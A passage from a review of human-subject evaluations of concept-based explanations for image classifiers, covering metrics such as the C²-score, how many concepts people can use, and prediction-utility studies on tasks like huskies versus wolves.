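Elisha and colleagues asked people to rate ConEx's lists of concepts for ten ImageNet classes on a ten-point scale. The lists scored 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class. ConEx measures how relevant each concept is to the class score, but it chooses the concepts without using the classifier's activations, so the ratings would have been much the same whatever the classifier relied on.

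The two kinds of test can also rank methods in opposite orders. In the same paper, MCD did better than ACE in the concept deletion and insertion tests, but participants matched ACE's concepts far more often than MCD's. Elisha and colleagues take their results to support the view that faithful explanations are also easier to understand. ConEx's lead on both kinds of test fits this view, but the order of MCD and ACE does not.

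### Automatic substitutes for human judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and Fel and colleagues count a metric for how well people understand concepts among the field's priorities. One candidate is the C²-score, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced with FaCT. It uses DINOv2, a large vision network trained without labels, to measure whether a concept marks similar things in different images.

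For each image $x$, DINOv2 provides a feature vector at every pixel. The score averages these vectors, giving more weight to the pixels that the concept's location map highlights most. The result, $E_x$, describes what the concept marks in that image. If $s_x$ is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on image $x$, the consistency of the concept is

$$\sum_{x \neq y} s_x\, s_y \cos(E_x, E_y),$$

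which is high when the images that activate the concept most have similar descriptions. The C²-score is the average consistency of a method's concepts minus the consistency of a "concept" with random maps.

The subtraction matters because images of one class resemble each other anyway. Random maps had a consistency of 0.0005 when the images came from all of ImageNet, but 0.40 when they came from a single class. Without the subtraction, a method that builds separate concepts for each class would get a high score simply because its images are alike. But consistency cannot exceed 1, so after the subtraction class-specific concepts can score at most about 0.6, while concepts shared across classes can score nearly 1. Comparisons between FaCT, which shares its concepts across classes, and CRAFT, which does not, therefore favour FaCT.

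Within the shared kind, FaCT's concepts in the last block of a ResNet-50 scored 0.37 and ordinary B-cos channels 0.09. The scores also agreed fairly well with people's ratings. For each of the 38 volunteers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the C²-scores of the late-layer concepts and the volunteer's ratings. It was positive for all 38, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. They acknowledge that a study designed for this purpose would be more informative, since the volunteers rated concepts one by one rather than ranking them.

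Elisha and colleagues propose two measures of alignment. The concept-class match is the cosine similarity between a concept vector and the gradient of the class logit. It is the concept sensitivity without the effect of the gradient's length. The vector-concept match is the average cosine similarity between a concept vector and the activations of new image segments that show the concept. ConEx scored higher than ACE, ICE and MCD on both measures in all five networks they tested.

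The vector-concept match can give a higher score to a vector that doesn't distinguish a concept than to one that does. Suppose striped segments have activations of (3, 1) and spotted ones (1, 3). The vector (1, −1) separates the two well, but its cosine similarity with the striped segments is only 0.45. The vector (1, 1) doesn't separate them, yet its similarity with both is 0.89. Subtracting the similarity to segments without the concept would fix this, much as the C²-score subtracts a random baseline.

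No automatic score of this kind can replace a test of faithfulness. A program that outlines a zebra's stripes while the network relies on grass would get a high C²-score, because stripes look alike from one zebra to the next. A channel that really does respond to both digital clocks and cauliflowers would get a low score.

### How many concepts people can use

An explanation can contain too many concepts even if people recognise each one. Some of the methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined use hundreds of concepts, and one uses 1,197. To find out how many concepts people can handle, they recruited 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

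Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 named concepts. For each of ten photographs of scenes, participants ticked the concepts they could see. The explanation was a weighted sum, so each ticked concept raised or lowered the scores of four possible classes, and the screen showed the scores as they changed. Participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class.

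| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column is calculated from the concepts participants ticked, not from their own guesses at the class. It shows how often those concepts gave the highest score to the class the network had predicted. The researchers chose photographs for which a correct list of concepts always led to that class, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100 per cent. The shortfall of about 35 points comes entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts.

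The concepts gave little or no advantage over example images. People shown eight concepts scored an average of 4.8 points higher than people shown examples, but individual scores had standard deviations between 22 and 30 points. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. People shown examples also took the least time.

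Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, based on the decline in recognition and people's stated preferences. When people chose between explanations of different lengths, knowing how many of the network's predictions each explained correctly, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 per cent chose 64. The prediction scores don't support any particular limit, because they were practically the same for 8 and 32 concepts and nobody attempted the task with 64. Still, people took about 45 seconds per photograph to go through 32 concepts, and it seems unlikely that many users would go through hundreds of concepts.

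The result also applies to only one form of explanation, a checklist of words. Someone who sees the three most important concepts as highlighted regions does not have to search the photograph for each one.

### Predicting the model's output

Most prediction tests of concept explanations follow the design that Colin and colleagues introduced for heatmaps. Participants predict the network's outputs on new images without explanations, so they have to learn a rule that carries over to those images and cannot read the answer off an explanation. The score is called the utility, and a value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

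Fel and colleagues applied this design to CRAFT and ACE. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and predicted the model's output for seven new ones. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz about the instructions or an easy question that checked whether they were paying attention. This left 22 to 32 people in each group, all from Mechanical Turk.

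The benefit depended strongly on the task:

- For a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted 94 per cent of the outputs correctly, against 62 per cent without explanations. The utility was 1.53, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method.
- For a network that classified leaves in ways that untrained people find hard to see, CRAFT's utility was 1.15. Two heatmap methods reached 1.13.
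- For a network that told kit foxes from red foxes, CRAFT's utility was 0.87. People did worse with the explanations than without them.

A version of CRAFT that showed only the groups of example crops, without location maps, scored 1.38, 1.12 and 0.88. So most of the benefit came from seeing what the concepts were, and the maps helped only in the first two tasks.

The figures for people without explanations apparently come from the earlier heatmap study, since all the participants Fel and colleagues list for this study saw either CRAFT or ACE. The two sets of recruits may have differed, which could explain a small difference on the leaves but could hardly explain a gain of 33 percentage points on the huskies.

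### A repeat with its own control groups

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, ran a similar test in which every comparison group was new. They recruited 531 people through Prolific, another online service, and kept the 465 who passed the screening. One group had no explanations. To test whether highlighting by itself changes how well people do, a control group saw bottom-up saliency maps, which usually mark whatever stands out in a picture regardless of the classifier. The remaining groups saw explanations from ACE, CRAFT or the new method, VisionLogic. VisionLogic blurs parts of an image to look for the regions that switch off the few units that were enough to produce the label.

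| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency control | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

On the huskies and wolves, VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition, including no explanation. On the otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant differences from ACE and CRAFT, but not from the group that had no explanation. Earlier studies had used statistical tests that assume normally distributed scores. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent and many participants were close to it, so Geng and colleagues used tests that don't assume a normal distribution.

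The utility score is hard to compare between tasks. Without explanations, people already predicted 89 per cent of the outputs for otters and beavers, so even perfect accuracy would have given a utility of only 1.12. VisionLogic cut their errors by more than four fifths, from 11 to 2 per cent. On the huskies it cut errors by just over half, from 32 to 15 per cent, yet received a higher utility score. The high starting accuracy also suggests that the otter and beaver task was easy. If a network is nearly always right about otters, anyone who can recognise an otter can predict its output without knowing how it works.

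CRAFT scored 0.89 on huskies and wolves, where Fel and colleagues had measured 1.53. The difference comes mostly from the people who were given CRAFT's explanations, who were 94 per cent correct in Fel and colleagues' study and 61 per cent correct in the later one. People without explanations were 62 and 68 per cent correct, respectively.

Geng and colleagues adapted the sets of images and used a different pool of participants. They also showed every method's explanations as boxes drawn on the images, so that differences in presentation would not favour any method. This is a reasonable precaution, but a box shows where a concept is, not what it is. In the original study, CRAFT reached a utility of 1.38 with only the groups of example crops, without showing where the concepts were. If the boxes replaced these crops, CRAFT lost the part that had helped most. The studies don't settle which of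 these changes mattered, but they do show that a utility score depends on how explanations are displayed as well as on the method.

VisionLogic's success also doesn't show that its boxes are precise. In a separate check on a ResNet-50, its search found a region that switched off the unit in 90 per cent of cases, but randomly placed rectangles of about the same area did so in 81 per cent. The median accepted region covered 46 per cent of the image. A box that large can still help people notice that a network relies on snow.

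### Why the foxes defeat every method

In both studies, people who saw explanations of any kind were no more accurate on the foxes than people who saw none. Fel and colleagues conclude only that the case needs more work, but the design suggests some reasons.

The husky task requires only one rule about the background, but in the fox task participants had to learn when the network would label a kit fox as a red fox. Knowing the animals did not help, because the network was wrong on half of Colin and colleagues' images. An explanation that lists ears, muzzle and fur covers features that both animals have, and gives little information about how large the ears must be before the label changes. Participants also had to judge ear size by eye in the test images, which came without explanations.

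The explanations may have distracted people from the animals. In the original design, people had about fifteen images to learn from, and studying an uninformative overlay left less time to study the animal. In the VisionLogic study, ACE and CRAFT scored 0.93 and 0.92 on the foxes, about the same as the saliency control's 0.93. In its own study, CRAFT scored 0.87, below the control's 0.94, but with groups this small the difference may be due to chance.

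The task was also easier in the version by Geng and colleagues. People without explanations correctly predicted 86 per cent of the fox outputs in that version, compared with 60 per cent in the figures that Fel and colleagues used. The adapted images probably included fewer of the network's mistakes. If so, the later study was a weaker test of whether explanations help people understand failures.

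### Telling a generalisation from a mistake

People often use explanations to judge whether a model works well, which requires more than recognising the concepts. Suppose a network labels a scene "dangerous" because children are playing football beside a railway track, and the explanation shows other pictures of children beside tracks, some running and some sitting. The different activities could be a good sign, because the danger comes from the track, not the football. If the pictures showed children playing football in a park, the network would have overlooked the track.

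Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people make this distinction. Thirty-three participants, recruited through a university, saw 60 railway scenes that an AI system had supposedly classified as dangerous or not. They decided whether each classification was correct, rated the system's performance, explained the rating and named the concept. There was no real AI system. Müller put together the groups of image snippets by hand, which allowed precise control over how they differed from the scene:

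- *Precise* concepts showed the same action and the same position relative to the tracks.
- *Generalisations* showed various actions but kept the position.
- *Wrong actions* showed one incorrect action throughout.
- *Wrong relations* showed the right action but various positions relative to the tracks.
- *Irrelevant* concepts matched only in something superficial, such as clothing.

Participants rated generalisations lower than precise concepts and about the same as wrong actions. Müller had expected generalisations to do as well as precise concepts and better than wrong actions. Participants were very sensitive to errors in the position relative to the tracks, so they knew which feature mattered, but they did not give the system credit for ignoring an irrelevant one.

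The participants' caution is understandable, because a handful of snippets showing different actions might come from a system that has learned a general concept of danger or from one that can't distinguish running from sitting. The instructions also let participants decide how much weight to give the classification and the match between concept and scene, so the ratings mix the two. Müller built the concepts by hand, so the study shows how people react to imprecise concepts but not how often real methods produce them.

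The finding still raises a problem for the recognition tests, because coherence ratings, intruder tasks and the C²-score all reward concepts whose examples look alike. This is sensible for "beak" or "stripes", but a good representation of a concept such as "person on the tracks" should cover scenes that look quite different, and these measures would give it a lower score. The C²-score's agreement with human ratings does not solve this, because people also seem to prefer examples that look alike.

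### From predictions to decisions

People who get better at predicting a model's output don't necessarily make better decisions with it. In the husky task, the correct answer for a husky on snow is "wolf", because that is what the network outputs, but someone using the network to identify animals needs to answer "husky". Knowing that the network associates snow with wolves should help, but only if the person checks the background each time and is willing to overrule the network.

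A test of decisions needs at least three groups: people who work alone, people who see the model's output, and people who see the output with an explanation. Suppose people working alone are right on 75 of 100 photographs and the model is right on 80. A persuasive but false explanation might lead people to accept every output, which would raise their score to 80. This gain would come entirely from the model's output, but without the second group, researchers could attribute it to the explanation. A good explanation would let people catch some of the model's 20 errors. If they caught half of them and overruled no correct outputs, they would reach 90.

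None of the recognition and prediction studies above has this design. Müller's participants judged a system but did not work with one, and their ratings could not show whether they would have relied on it at the right moments. Some research on collaboration between people and machines uses concept explanations, but with models that compute their output from the concepts. A user who sees that such a model has wrongly detected "stripes" can switch the concept off and get a new output. Post hoc explanations don't allow this correction, so good results with those models do not carry over to them.

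### Participants and pictures

The people in these studies were mostly online workers, students and volunteers. This hardly matters for a task like recognising a wheel, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect their recognition results to hold regardless of expertise. They are less sure about preferences, since a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation than a casual user. The machine-learning experts in the CRAFT study found more intruders than the lay people, but many of these experts came from the researchers' own laboratories and companies, and may have been more motivated as well as more knowledgeable.

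The choice of classes is a greater limitation. Lay participants can recognise a husky, and if they notice snow in the explanations, they know it shouldn't decide the label. They couldn't name most of the concepts in a retinal scan or a photograph of a skin lesion, or tell a legitimate concept from a shortcut. A specialist could do both, but might also be quicker to see a familiar sign in an ambiguous group of patches. Results from huskies don't show which of these effects would be stronger.
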